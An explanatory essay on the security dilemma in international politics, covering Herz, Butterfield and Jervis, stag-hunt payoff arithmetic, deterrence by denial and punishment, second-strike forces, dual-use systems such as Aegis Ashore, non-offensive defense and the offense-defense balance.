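# The Security Dilemma, Defensive Systems with Offensive Uses, and How AI Might Change Arms Races

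## What is the security dilemma?

The security dilemma occurs in international politics when the steps a state takes to be safer make other states less safe, so that they respond in kind. For example, a government buys warships to protect its trade, and its neighbor responds by buying some too. Both have spent money, and each now faces a better-armed rival. Scholars use the idea to explain how countries that want only to keep what they have can end up in arms races, crises and sometimes wars. The term dates from 1950, early in the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, though the pattern is much older. It can arise with any means of protection that would also help an attacker, including today's AI systems that track hidden weapons, defend computer networks or guard territory.

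### Anarchy and uncertainty

Political scientists call international politics anarchic, meaning only that no authority stands above states to make laws, enforce them and protect the law-abiding. A state under attack has no police to call and must rely on its own forces and any allies that come to its aid.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted states with private citizens. Someone worried about burglars can bar the windows, avoid dark streets or move to a safer neighborhood, and these steps need not alarm anyone but criminals. States often lack such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be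 a weapon of attack. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought the British were partly right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

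The security dilemma would matter less if governments could know each other's intentions. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, give two reasons why they cannot. First, weapons are ambiguous. A shield looks defensive until its owner also picks up a sword, so a weapon's purpose depends on the rest of the arsenal and the plan for using it. Second, no government can fully know what another country's leaders are thinking, and those leaders keep much of what they do secret and sometimes deceive.

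Good intelligence helps a state judge a rival's present intentions much more than its future ones. Jervis points out that leaders who sincerely accept the existing order cannot bind their successors, or even their later selves, to it. A rival that is peaceful today may hold the same missiles in ten years under a different leader. Some theorists, such as the political scientist Barry Posen, whom Booth and Wheeler quote, conclude that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Taken literally, that is too strong, since many neighboring states live in stable peace without ever being certain of each other. States also have to consider how likely the worst is and how bad it would be.

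### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

The political scientist John Herz coined the term. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) traced the problem to a social arrangement rather than to anyone's character. Groups that live side by side without belonging to a higher unity must each worry that the others will attack, dominate or annihilate them. When one group acquires more power to protect itself, the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, the competition has no natural stopping point. Herz called this a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" and applied it to human groups through most of known history, with the nuclear standoff as the extreme case.

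The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar view by studying past wars. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture republished in a 1951 book, Butterfield (1950) observed that people at war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find that both sides were partly right, though one was too wilful and the other too proud, and that an underlying predicament had set them at cross-purposes. In this account, fear drives the conflict. Each side knows that its own intentions are peaceful and cannot feel the fear it causes in the other, so it attributes the other's precautions to malice.

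Herz and Butterfield disagreed about where the fear comes from and whether anyone can escape it. Herz attributed it to anarchy, and Butterfield blamed "man's universal sin", a phrase that QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026) puts at the center of his thought. Butterfield also saw no prospect that leaders would overcome their mutual suspicion, while Herz thought they might, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz. Hans Morgenthau, another theorist of the period, held that conflict is built into social life and that people follow their interests and emotions even when they know better. If so, understanding a rival's intentions correctly would often change little. This is a serious objection to Butterfield, who treated war as fundamentally a misunderstanding, but a weaker one to the claim that some conflicts arise from misunderstanding.

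Jervis made the more limited claim that a security dilemma exists when many of the ways a state can protect itself make other states less safe. This definition does not require sin, or even a misunderstanding. It also allows the dilemma to vary in severity, which Jervis argued depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether states can tell forces built for attack from forces built for defense.

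### A game with numbers

Jervis used Rousseau's stag hunt to show why peaceful states might fail to cooperate. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a meal he likes less and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts his companions will chase the rabbit.

For states, staying at one's post means restraint and chasing the rabbit means arming. Jervis ranked the four outcomes without measuring them. Suppose that they are worth 4, 3, 2 and 0, with state A's payoff first in each cell:

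| | B holds back | B arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The dilemma appears in the top row and the left column. If A arms while B holds back, B's payoff falls from 4 to 0, whatever A's reasons for arming.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. If A holds back, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 4*p*. If A arms, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as arming when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

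So A may be better off arming even if B will probably hold back. If A puts the chance of B's restraint at 60 percent (*p* = 0.6), restraint is worth 2.4 to A and arming is worth 2.6. If B makes the same estimate of A, both arm and each gets 2, although both would have preferred mutual restraint to any other outcome. This can happen even if both reasoned well and 60 percent was the right estimate given the evidence each had.

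A may also doubt whether B trusts it. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is peaceful, and an 80 percent chance that a peaceful B would trust A enough to hold back. A then sees a 64 percent chance that B will hold back, which is just under the threshold, so A arms. Jervis describes the same regress among the hunters. If a man voices his suspicions, the others expect him to desert, which makes them more likely to desert, which makes it sensible for him to do so.

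Officials have reasoned in nearly this way. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Britain worried about Russian access to India. W. G. Nicholson wrote that a line built by Britain alone would give it a considerable defensive advantage, while one built by Russia alone would give Russia a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the two lines would cancel out at great expense, but Nicholson favored building because that was still better for Britain than being the only one without a railway. He left out the case in which neither side built, and he classed much the same kind of railway as defensive if it was British and offensive if it was Russian.

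The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs. It equals what a state loses by trusting a rival that then arms (2 − 0 = 2), divided by the sum of that loss and what the state gains by trusting a rival that holds back (4 − 3 = 1). If an unarmed state could expect 1 instead of 0 when its rival arms, the threshold would drop to 1/2. If instead mutual restraint were worth 6 rather than 4, it would drop to 2/5.

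Jervis regards the first of these quantities, the harm a state suffers if it trusts wrongly, as the strongest driver of the dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the continent calmly because the sea gave it time to respond after an aggressor had revealed itself. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait that long, so its chancellor Metternich claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller states. Americans disagreed about the same kind of risk when they debated whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States could withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

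The prisoner's dilemma swaps the top two payoffs of the stag hunt, so that arming against a restrained rival yields 4 and mutual restraint yields 3. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average and arming 2 + 2*p*, which is larger for every *p* from 0 to 1. Even a state certain that its rival will hold back does better by arming. Believable reassurance can be enough to produce cooperation in the stag hunt, but it achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where cooperation needs an enforcer or different payoffs. When the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each loses future gains if cooperation breaks down, and Jervis then analyzes the two games in similar terms.

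### Fear or ambition

A state that wants its neighbor's territory for its own sake, rather than for security, is not in a security dilemma, and neither is the neighbor once it recognizes this. Booth and Wheeler call the neighbor's problem a strategic challenge. The neighbor's situation may be desperate, but it is no longer uncertain about what its rival wants. However, a government can mistake a defensive rival for an aggressor, or an aggressor for a defensive rival.

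Britain faced the security dilemma with Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s. Confronting Germany might inflame German nationalism, which the Treaty of Versailles had already aggravated, but accepting German rearmament might let Germany get ahead if an arms race followed. Jervis argues that British views about the causes of the First World War inclined the government to believe Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. The resulting policy would have suited a Germany with such grievances, but Jervis writes that it "helped destroy Europe" when applied to the Germany that existed.

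The two kinds of state often cannot be told apart by their conduct alone. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, prefers the terms "greedy" and "not-greedy" because the usual label for the second kind, "status quo" power, suggests that such a state will be passive. But a state that does not want to expand may still start a war if it thinks its safety requires one.

The two possible misjudgments correspond to two models of how wars begin. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a set of course notes on a 1976 book by Jervis, describes both. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another, expecting this to improve its behavior, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more, until a minor difference becomes a confrontation. In the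 deterrence model, one state first makes the mistake of conceding something. The other takes the concession for weakness and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the other doesn't believe the warning and goes too far.

A government that responds to a rival's military build-up with one of its own can make things better or worse, depending on why the rival armed. The government cannot observe that reason. If the rival armed out of fear, the response confirms the fear and makes restraint seem less safe to the rival. If the rival armed to take something, the response makes taking it harder, whereas holding back would have invited the attempt.

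Leaders often assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious, which makes them more likely to see a rival's objections as a sign of aggression. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty that founded NATO. Acheson agreed, and said that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis quotes the exchange as an example of a trap in reasoning, in which leaders who are sure a rival has nothing to fear can only take its objections as proof of its guilt.

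Van Evera (2018), in *Three Types of Spirals*, distinguishes between spirals that grow from such errors and spirals that happen without any error. In 1950, American forces advanced toward the Yalu, the river between Korea and China, without the US government realizing that China saw a vital interest in keeping them away. Understanding China's fears better could have prevented this mistake. In other cases, a government knows that its arms threaten others and will provoke them, but sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera uses the term "security dilemma" only for these cases, which is narrower than most usage. Empathy does little for governments in that position, which need either better evidence about each other or less threatening ways to protect themselves.

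The MIT OpenCourseWare notes list conditions for choosing between firmness and conciliation. Firmness is safest when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, because such a state is testing whether others have recognized its aims. Conciliation is safer when the rival's claims are legitimate, or when the rival at least believes they are. It is riskier toward a strong state, which is more likely to think its threats won the concession, and riskier still when the concession would help the rival seize more. These tests are sensible, but the most important one requires knowing whether the rival is an aggressor, which is often uncertain in a security dilemma.

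The name "deterrence model" is also misleading. Deterrence ordinarily means preventing an attack, either by threatening to hurt the attacker or by making the attack likely to fail, and a state caught in a spiral may need it as much as any other. Someone can believe in deterrence and still reject all five of the model's much stronger assumptions. As Glaser explains, these are that the adversary is highly expansionist, that the two sides have few interests in common, that the adversary knows the defender is peaceful, that it sees concessions as weakness, and that it judges the defender's resolve on one issue by how the defender acts on others.

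Glaser's larger complaint is that the two models leave out an important kind of rival, the state that is both greedy and insecure. Such a state would expand if expansion were easy, and it also fears attack. Concessions may encourage it to expand, while offensive weapons make it more afraid. He adds that a government that cannot tell which model fits its rival may arrive at much the same policy as one facing a greedy and insecure rival. Both governments have reason to make conquest difficult without making the rival feel less safe, which generally means avoiding offensive forces and choosing purely defensive ones when they are available.

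## Why do defensive systems keep offensive potential?

Few states manage to buy only defensive forces, which could protect them without frightening their neighbors. One of the two main ways to prevent an attack requires weapons that can reach into the attacker's country, and much of the equipment for stopping an attack also helps in making one.

### Punishment and denial

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished fending off an attack from making someone afraid to attempt it. A fortified border obstructs even an invader who isn't afraid, while a threat of retaliation works only through fear. At the time, the United States was threatening the Soviet Union with perhaps a hundred million deaths in reply to a surprise attack. Schelling pointed out that these deaths could not stop the attack, because they would come after it.

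Strategists still use two terms that the political scientist Glenn Snyder popularized. Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by making it likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment prevents one by threatening to hurt the attacker. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* summarizes Snyder's view that punishment threatens far more damage, but that the defender may hesitate to inflict it for fear of retaliation on the same scale. Denial threatens less damage with more certainty, and an attacker can more easily estimate the losses it would cause.

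Yamashita gives a formula by the political scientist Alexander George that shows how the two compare. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

*p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

where *p* is the probability that the defender responds, *C* is the attacker's cost, *R* is the further damage it expects from the response, and *B* is what it hopes to gain. Rearranged, the condition is *p* > *B*/(*B* + *C* + *R*). Suppose the prize is worth 10. If nuclear retaliation would cost the attacker 100, deterrence holds whenever the chance of retaliation is above 9 percent. If resistance at the border would cost it only 15, the defender has to be more than 40 percent likely to resist, though a country under invasion usually is.

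The formula assumes that the attacker loses its prize whenever the defender responds. This assumption fits denial better than punishment, since an attacker can suffer retaliation and still keep what it took. Denial and punishment also overlap in practice, because an army that blocks an invasion hurts the invader too. Snyder did not think anyone could draw an absolutely sharp line between them.

Deterrence by punishment requires more of a state's weapons than deterrence by denial does. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) notes that the attacker must know the weapons can reach it and get past its defenses. For most of history, a state had to beat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the country behind it. Schelling observed that the Allies in the First World War could not inflict decisive suffering on the Germans until they had defeated the German army.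 In the Second World War, Germany's V-2 rockets flew over the armies and hit Britain directly, but their warheads were not destructive enough to matter.

According to Kirkus Reviews, Snyder argued that the same weapons had once served equally well to deter an attack and to defend against it, but that this changed with the long-range bomber and then nuclear weapons. A state with nuclear weapons on bombers and missiles could devastate an enemy's homeland without first winning the war, so it could deter an attack that it had no means of stopping. But any weapon that can destroy a city in retaliation can also be used to destroy one without provocation.

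### Second-strike capability and counterforce

Deterrence by punishment requires a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate. In the 1950s many commentators thought a few hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten American bombers with ten such bombs would make aggression folly even for a Russia with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that even if the ten bombers were in extremely strong shelters at ten separate places, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million. A surviving bomber would still have to receive the order, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy a target that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated.

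Vulnerable forces can invite the attack they are supposed to prevent. In 1941 the United States had B-17 bombers in the Philippines, partly to deter Japan. The lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) describe how the bombers were lined up for takeoff, which made them an attractive target, and Japan struck them on the ground.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) concluded that a balance between nuclear rivals is stable only when neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Two gunfighters who can each kill the other are not safe, because whoever shoots first lives. If both were sure of surviving long enough to return fire, neither would have a reason to shoot first. Similarly, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving.

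Schelling used a calculation to show that more weapons can sometimes make a balance safer. Suppose a defender needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200, one at each. If the defender has 400, the attacker must destroy three-quarters of them, which takes two shots at each, or more than 800. If the defender has 800, the attacker needs three shots at each, or more than 2,400. Quadrupling the defender's force therefore multiplies the number of missiles the attacker needs by twelve. Schelling thought this model too simplified to justify an arms race, and later technology weakened the argument further, because a missile carrying several warheads, as American ones did from 1970, could threaten several others.

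Counterforce is the use of weapons against an enemy's weapons, especially its nuclear forces. Schelling called a weapon that can hurt only people "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by firing it first. A weapon that can destroy missiles and bombers is most useful before they have left the ground, so its owner has a reason to strike first. By this reasoning, a rival should find missiles aimed at its cities more reassuring than missiles aimed at its silos.

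There was also a humane case for counterforce, since it might save many lives once a war had begun. Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), a blog post, reprints Schelling's account of a June 1962 speech by Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary. McNamara proposed that even in a general war the United States should aim at the enemy's military forces, to give the enemy the strongest possible incentive to spare American cities. But this requires many accurate weapons, and a rival that sees them has to wonder whether they are meant for retaliation or a first strike. Wohlstetter wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that a force able to blunt a badly executed attack might suggest an intention to strike first, unless its owner also had a very strong second-strike capability.

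### Retaliation and shields

Defense takes on offensive uses in five ways: it can rely on the threat of retaliation, shield an attacker from retaliation, use equipment that also works for attack, strike threats at their source, or depend on warning sensors that also find targets.

A recent plan to put American missiles in Germany shows how deterring an attack by threatening retaliation requires weapons that can also be used offensively. In July 2024 the White House announced periodic deployments of Tomahawk cruise missiles, SM-6 anti-aircraft missiles and an experimental hypersonic weapon. According to Gazeta.ru's *«Ситуация обострилась». Трамп может лишить Германию обещанных Байденом ракет Tomahawk* (2026), a Russian news article, Washington presented the plan as an answer to the Iskander missiles that Russia had placed in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. The Tomahawks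 had conventional warheads and a range of about 1,600 kilometers, enough to strike deep inside Russia from Germany. They were meant to deter Russia, but Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, called them an element of intimidation. President Putin said that if they arrived, Russia would stop holding back from deploying medium- and shorter-range missiles of its own.

The planned deployment of American missiles to Germany never happened. *US likely to cancel missile deal with Germany* (Şimşek, 2026) cites a Politico report that American officials shelved it partly because they feared Russian retaliation. The US was also short of missiles after the war with Iran, and President Trump had quarreled with the German chancellor, so it is unclear how much the fear of provoking Russia affected the decision.

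A defensive system has an offensive use when it protects a state from retaliation for its own attack. In 1939 Germany sent nearly all its tanks to invade Poland and left weaker forces to hold its western border behind a line of fortifications. The line made the invasion less risky because France, Poland's ally, would have had to attack through it to retaliate. Between nuclear powers, even a missile defense too weak to stop a full attack might stop the few missiles the other side had left after a first strike.

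A nuclear arsenal can also serve as this kind of shield. CNA, an American research organization, warned that a nuclear-armed adversary might feel free to use conventional force against US allies because it expected its nuclear weapons to keep the United States out. Jervis, drawing on Snyder, described a more general form of this problem, the stability-instability paradox. If neither side dares to start an all-out nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight smaller ones. So the second-strike forces that Schelling wanted both sides to have can make it safer for one of them to attack a third country.

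### Equipment that does both jobs

In February 2008 the US Navy used a missile defense interceptor to shoot down a failed American reconnaissance satellite that was about to fall to Earth with more than 1,000 pounds of hydrazine, a toxic fuel, on board. The Missile Defense Agency's official account, *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*, explains that the government chose Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles on warships, largely because it had hit ballistic missiles in 13 of 15 attempts. Engineers modified three SM-3 interceptors and the ships' systems, and the crews trained for the new task. On February 20 the cruiser *Lake Erie* fired one interceptor, which struck the satellite about 153 miles up, according to American Forces Press Service's *Navy missile hits decaying satellite over Pacific Ocean* (2008).

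The conversion was possible because a low satellite, like a ballistic missile's warhead during most of a long flight, coasts above the atmosphere on a path that trackers can predict. The SM-3 destroys either by colliding with it. According to the system's maker, Lockheed Martin (2008), the ship's own radar detected the satellite and its computers calculated the shot. The mission does not show that every such ship could destroy satellites in any orbit. The satellite that *Lake Erie* hit was already falling, many military satellites orbit far higher, and the Missile Defense Agency described the mission as a one-time event. But a rival that relies on satellites in low orbits has reason to see SM-3s as a possible threat to them.

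The SM-3 is also at the center of a longer-running dispute. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It did not cover missiles at sea, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. The United States later built land-based versions of its naval missile defense, called Aegis Ashore, in Romania and Poland. The Romanian site opened in May 2016, and each site was designed to hold 24 SM-3s. The sites use the Mk 41, a vertical launcher that ships use to fire both SM-3s and Tomahawks.

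Moscow argued that Aegis Ashore put a US cruise-missile launcher on land, which the INF Treaty forbade. TASS, the Russian state news agency, carried the foreign ministry's complaint in April 2017. That December, VOA, the US government broadcaster, reported Putin's claim that the interceptors would be easy to replace with attack missiles. The Pentagon official Brian McKeon had already responded to the Russian argument while the sites were under construction, according to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*. He said that an Aegis Ashore site may look much like the system on a cruiser, but that it lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch a land-attack missile, and that nobody had ever tested it with a Tomahawk.

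The United States left the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019, accusing Russia of violating it with a missile of its own. On August 18, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 on an island off California, and the missile hit its target after flying more than 500 kilometers (Dahlgren 2019, *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*). The test showed that a Mk 41 on land can launch a Tomahawk, but it used a mobile launcher, as Willett noted in *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF*, so it did not show that the Romanian site could do the same. McKeon may have correctly described what the sites could do when he spoke, but Russian planners also had to consider what the sites could do after a refit, and software is hard to see from outside.

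An inspection might have settled whether the launch tubes held Tomahawks. In January 2022 the United States offered to discuss ways of confirming that there were none in Romania or Poland, provided that Russia opened two missile bases of Washington's choosing to inspection, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals*. Russia invaded Ukraine four weeks later, and nothing came of the offer.

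### Striking early and finding targets

A weapon is usually easier to destroy before its owner fires it. On November 20, 2026, three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles came down in Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, then asked NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles and drones before they reached its territory, according to The Korea Times' *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026). The idea, which came from Ukraine, was to shoot at missiles already in flight outside NATO's borders. Several ministers were willing to discuss it, but NATO's secretary-general said there was no consensus for joint action over Ukraine, and the US secretary of state warned that the war might spread.

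The Polish request stopped well short of striking the bombers that launch the missiles. Bombers launch Kh-101s in the air, so destroying a bomber on its runway removes its whole load of missiles at once. Ukraine did this in June 2025, when drones smuggled into Russia in trucks hit bombers at several airfields. Ukraine was defending its cities, but the raid was also a counterforce attack because some of the bombers belonged to Russia's nuclear forces. A country still at peace faces a worse problem, because it has to decide that a rival's bombers are about to attack before any have taken off.

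Planners have long treated offensive weapons as a means of protection. In the 1960s the US general Glenn Kent led a study of every program that might reduce the damage from a nuclear attack. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recounts that the options included missile defenses, warning systems, fallout shelters, and offensive weapons that could destroy Soviet forces before they attacked. His team concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of these investments more cheaply by enlarging its attack.

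Warning sensors can also have offensive uses. After the missiles fell on Poland, NATO sent an AWACS, a radar aircraft that can watch the sky over a large area. Polish and Swedish fighters had been in the air that day, and according to Világgazdaság's *Rendkívüli intézkedést hozott a NATO* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report, one Swedish pilot had permission to shoot but could not identify the missile in bad weather. An AWACS shares its radar picture with fighters, warships and command centers, and it can help guide combat aircraft to their targets. A warning would have been of little use to the pilot unless it helped find the missile, but the same guidance would help fighters protect bombers on their way into Russia.

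The stakes are higher when the sensors find nuclear weapons. Schelling discussed the case of submarines, which seemed likely to be the safest place for retaliatory missiles. The US Navy had to look for ways to detect Soviet submarines, because the Soviet Union might find a method first and the search would help American submarines hide. Yet Schelling thought Americans should also hope that the problem had no solution. AI that searches sensor data for missile launchers or submarines would raise the same difficulty. Cyber defense raises a similar one, because someone who studies a rival's networks to get early warning of an intrusion also learns how to break into them.

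### Could a state build forces that only defend?

In the late 1970s and 1980s, some European researchers tried to design armies that could stop an invasion and do nothing else. They called the idea non-offensive defense, or described its aim as a "structural inability to attack". NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, faced each other across Germany with thousands of tanks, and each could see the other's tanks as preparation for an invasion. The West German researcher Horst Afheldt proposed replacing most of NATO's armored forces there with small units of light infantry, spread across the country with anti-tank missiles and supported by rocket artillery of limited range. A West German study group proposed keeping some tanks but making them dependent on a network of infantry positions and supply depots, so that they could not fight for long away from the depots.

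The designs relied on equipment that is hard to take on an invasion. Minefields and bunkers are fixed in place, and a missile with a range of 30 kilometers threatens only an army that has come close. Dispersed infantry is also not a concentrated target like the bombers lined up in the Philippines, so an enemy gains little by striking early and the defender need not rush. Such forces can also be effective. In 2023, Russian minefields and trenches in southern Ukraine stopped a Ukrainian offensive that had Western tanks.

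In stag hunt terms, forces built for non-offensive defense reduce what a state loses by wrongly trusting its rival, so it can show restraint with less confidence in that rival. This approach had some influence on policy. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with the assault-landing and river-crossing units that an invading army would need.

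Even so, fortifications are not purely defensive when they are part of a larger plan. In 2023, Russian mines protected land that Russia had seized and Ukraine was trying to recover. Germany's western fortifications had similarly protected its western border while it invaded Poland.

The same campaign shows how little a defensive army can do for a distant ally. France had promised to help Poland, but it had invested heavily in the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its border with Germany, and its generals planned for a long defensive war. French troops advanced a few miles into Germany, then withdrew. To relieve Poland, France would have needed an army able to attack Germany, and Germany could have called such an army a threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling noted that nobody doubted Churchill's promise that the British would fight on their own beaches, but that declaring war over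 Poland was a deliberate choice, and a state has to work to make others believe in advance that it will make such a choice.

An army that has stopped an invader halfway across the country must attack to retake the rest, and it will face the invader's own mines and trenches. Supporters of non-offensive defense could reply that a force able to stop an invasion at the border would never need to retake territory. The spider-and-web proposal was a compromise that kept enough armor to counterattack at home. But a tank that can retake a town on one side of a border can usually take a town on the other side if it has the supplies to get there.

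Non-offensive defense is least effective against nuclear threats. Scattered infantry was attractive partly because it makes a poor target for a nuclear weapon, but the cities behind it are still vulnerable. A state that wants to deter a nuclear attack needs either its own retaliatory weapons or an ally's promise to retaliate. NATO relied on the American promise because its ground forces were much weaker than the Soviet ones. Yamashita explains that once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, Europeans doubted that Washington would risk American cities to protect theirs.

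Schelling thought that threats of limited retaliation could preserve some of the promise's force. Others wanted to make the threat of nuclear war more believable by limiting the damage the United States would suffer in one. Yamashita quotes the Japanese strategist Shinichi Ogawa, who held that counterforce weapons were the most effective way to do this. If he was right, the weapons that best reassure a distant ally also most endanger a rival's second-strike capability.

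## When does one state's defense threaten another?

Almost any means of protection can also help an attacker, but how much it helps varies enormously. Jervis argued that two variables largely determine how much one state's precautions endanger another. The first is the offense-defense balance, or how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defense. The second is offense-defense differentiation, or whether other states can tell forces built for defense from forces built for attack.

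### The balance as a ratio of costs

Offense has the advantage, in Jervis's words, when "it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own. He divided this into two questions. The one that matters most for arms races is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The one that matters most in a crisis is whether a state does better to strike first with the forces it already has or to wait.

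Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, used the budget question to define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. They treated the advantage of striking first separately. If it takes $3 billion of forces to capture a province guarded by $1 billion of forces, the balance is 3. Higher numbers favor the defender.

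Call this ratio *r*, so that an attack succeeds when the attacker spends more than *r* times what the defender spends. Suppose that states A and B buy the same kind of forces, equally useful for attack and defense, and spend *a* and *b*. A is safe if *b* ≤ *ra*, and B is safe if *a* ≤ *rb*. Together these conditions imply *b* ≤ *ra* ≤ *r*²*b*, so both states can be safe only if *r* is at least 1, in which case equal spending is enough. If *r* is below 1, no pair of budgets makes both states safe.

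With *r* = 3, both states are safe as long as neither spends more than three times as much as the other. If A spends 100, B can spend anything from 34 to 300 without endangering either state. If B raises its spending to 360, A needs to spend only 20 more to be safe again, and that increase doesn't threaten B. Jervis described this pattern, in which each reaction is smaller than the increase that provoked it, so the reactions die out.

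With *r* = 0.8, a state must outspend its rival by 25 percent to be safe. If A spends 100, B needs 125. A then needs 156, B needs 195, and after ten such moves the last state to act is spending more than nine times the original amount. This can happen even if neither state wants the other's land. Stopping at equal budgets would be no safer, because each could then conquer the other by attacking first.

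Even when *r* is above 1, two peaceful states may race if they are very cautious. Suppose each insists on being safe against twice the other's forces, in case its estimates are wrong. Both can have this margin only if *r* is at least 2. If each insists on being safe against four times the other's forces, they will race even with *r* = 3. A state that fears two rivals at once, as Germany did before 1914, has a similar problem. Three equally armed states, each worried that the other two will combine against it, are all safe only if *r* is at least 2.

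Surprise can also undo a balance that favors defense. Suppose *r* is 1.5 and both states spend 100, so neither could win an ordinary attack. If whichever state strikes first can destroy half the other's forces before they fight, the attacker faces only 50 and needs just over 75 to win. It has 100, so each state is in danger if it waits.

Japanese negotiators reasoned along these lines at the London naval conference of 1930. Japan wanted a fleet of heavy cruisers 70 percent as strong as the American one, but the United States would agree only to 60 percent. A Japanese spokesman said that the missing ten percent made it possible for America to attack. An American fleet of 100 is 1.67 times as strong as a fleet of 60, but only 1.43 times as strong as a fleet of 70. In effect, the Japanese put *r*, counted in ships instead of money, between those two figures. Jervis notes that American naval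 officers agreed that a ratio of ten to six would endanger Japan's supremacy in its own waters.

Geography affects *r* as much as weapons do. An attacker crossing an ocean or a mountain range can use only part of its forces at a time. States can sometimes raise *r* by agreement. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. This left Japan's fleet too small to win far from home, and an American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific without well-protected bases.

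### When others can tell the forces apart

Now suppose that states can buy forces that only defend, and that other states can recognize these forces as defensive. A's safety then depends on its own defensive spending and on B's spending on attack forces, but no longer on B's defensive spending. Two peaceful states can both be safe at any value of *r* by buying no attack forces.

The arms race with *r* = 0.8 also stops. If B keeps 40 units of attack forces, A needs 50 units of defensive forces. B has no reason to respond, because A cannot use those forces against it. But if attacking is very cheap, protection gets expensive. With *r* = 0.1, A would need 400 units to offset the same 40. Jervis expected that a peaceful state in that position might buy offensive weapons instead, even though they would threaten others.

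He saw further benefits where offensive and defensive forces differ. Peaceful states can identify each other by what they buy. They also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first build offensive forces, which usually takes time and is hard to hide. Finally, they can agree to ban the weapons that attackers need, as President Roosevelt proposed to the Geneva Disarmament Conference in 1933.

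Diplomats at the interwar conferences argued about whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that practical people could see that some weapons were clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even without a precise dividing line. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to a state planning an attack.

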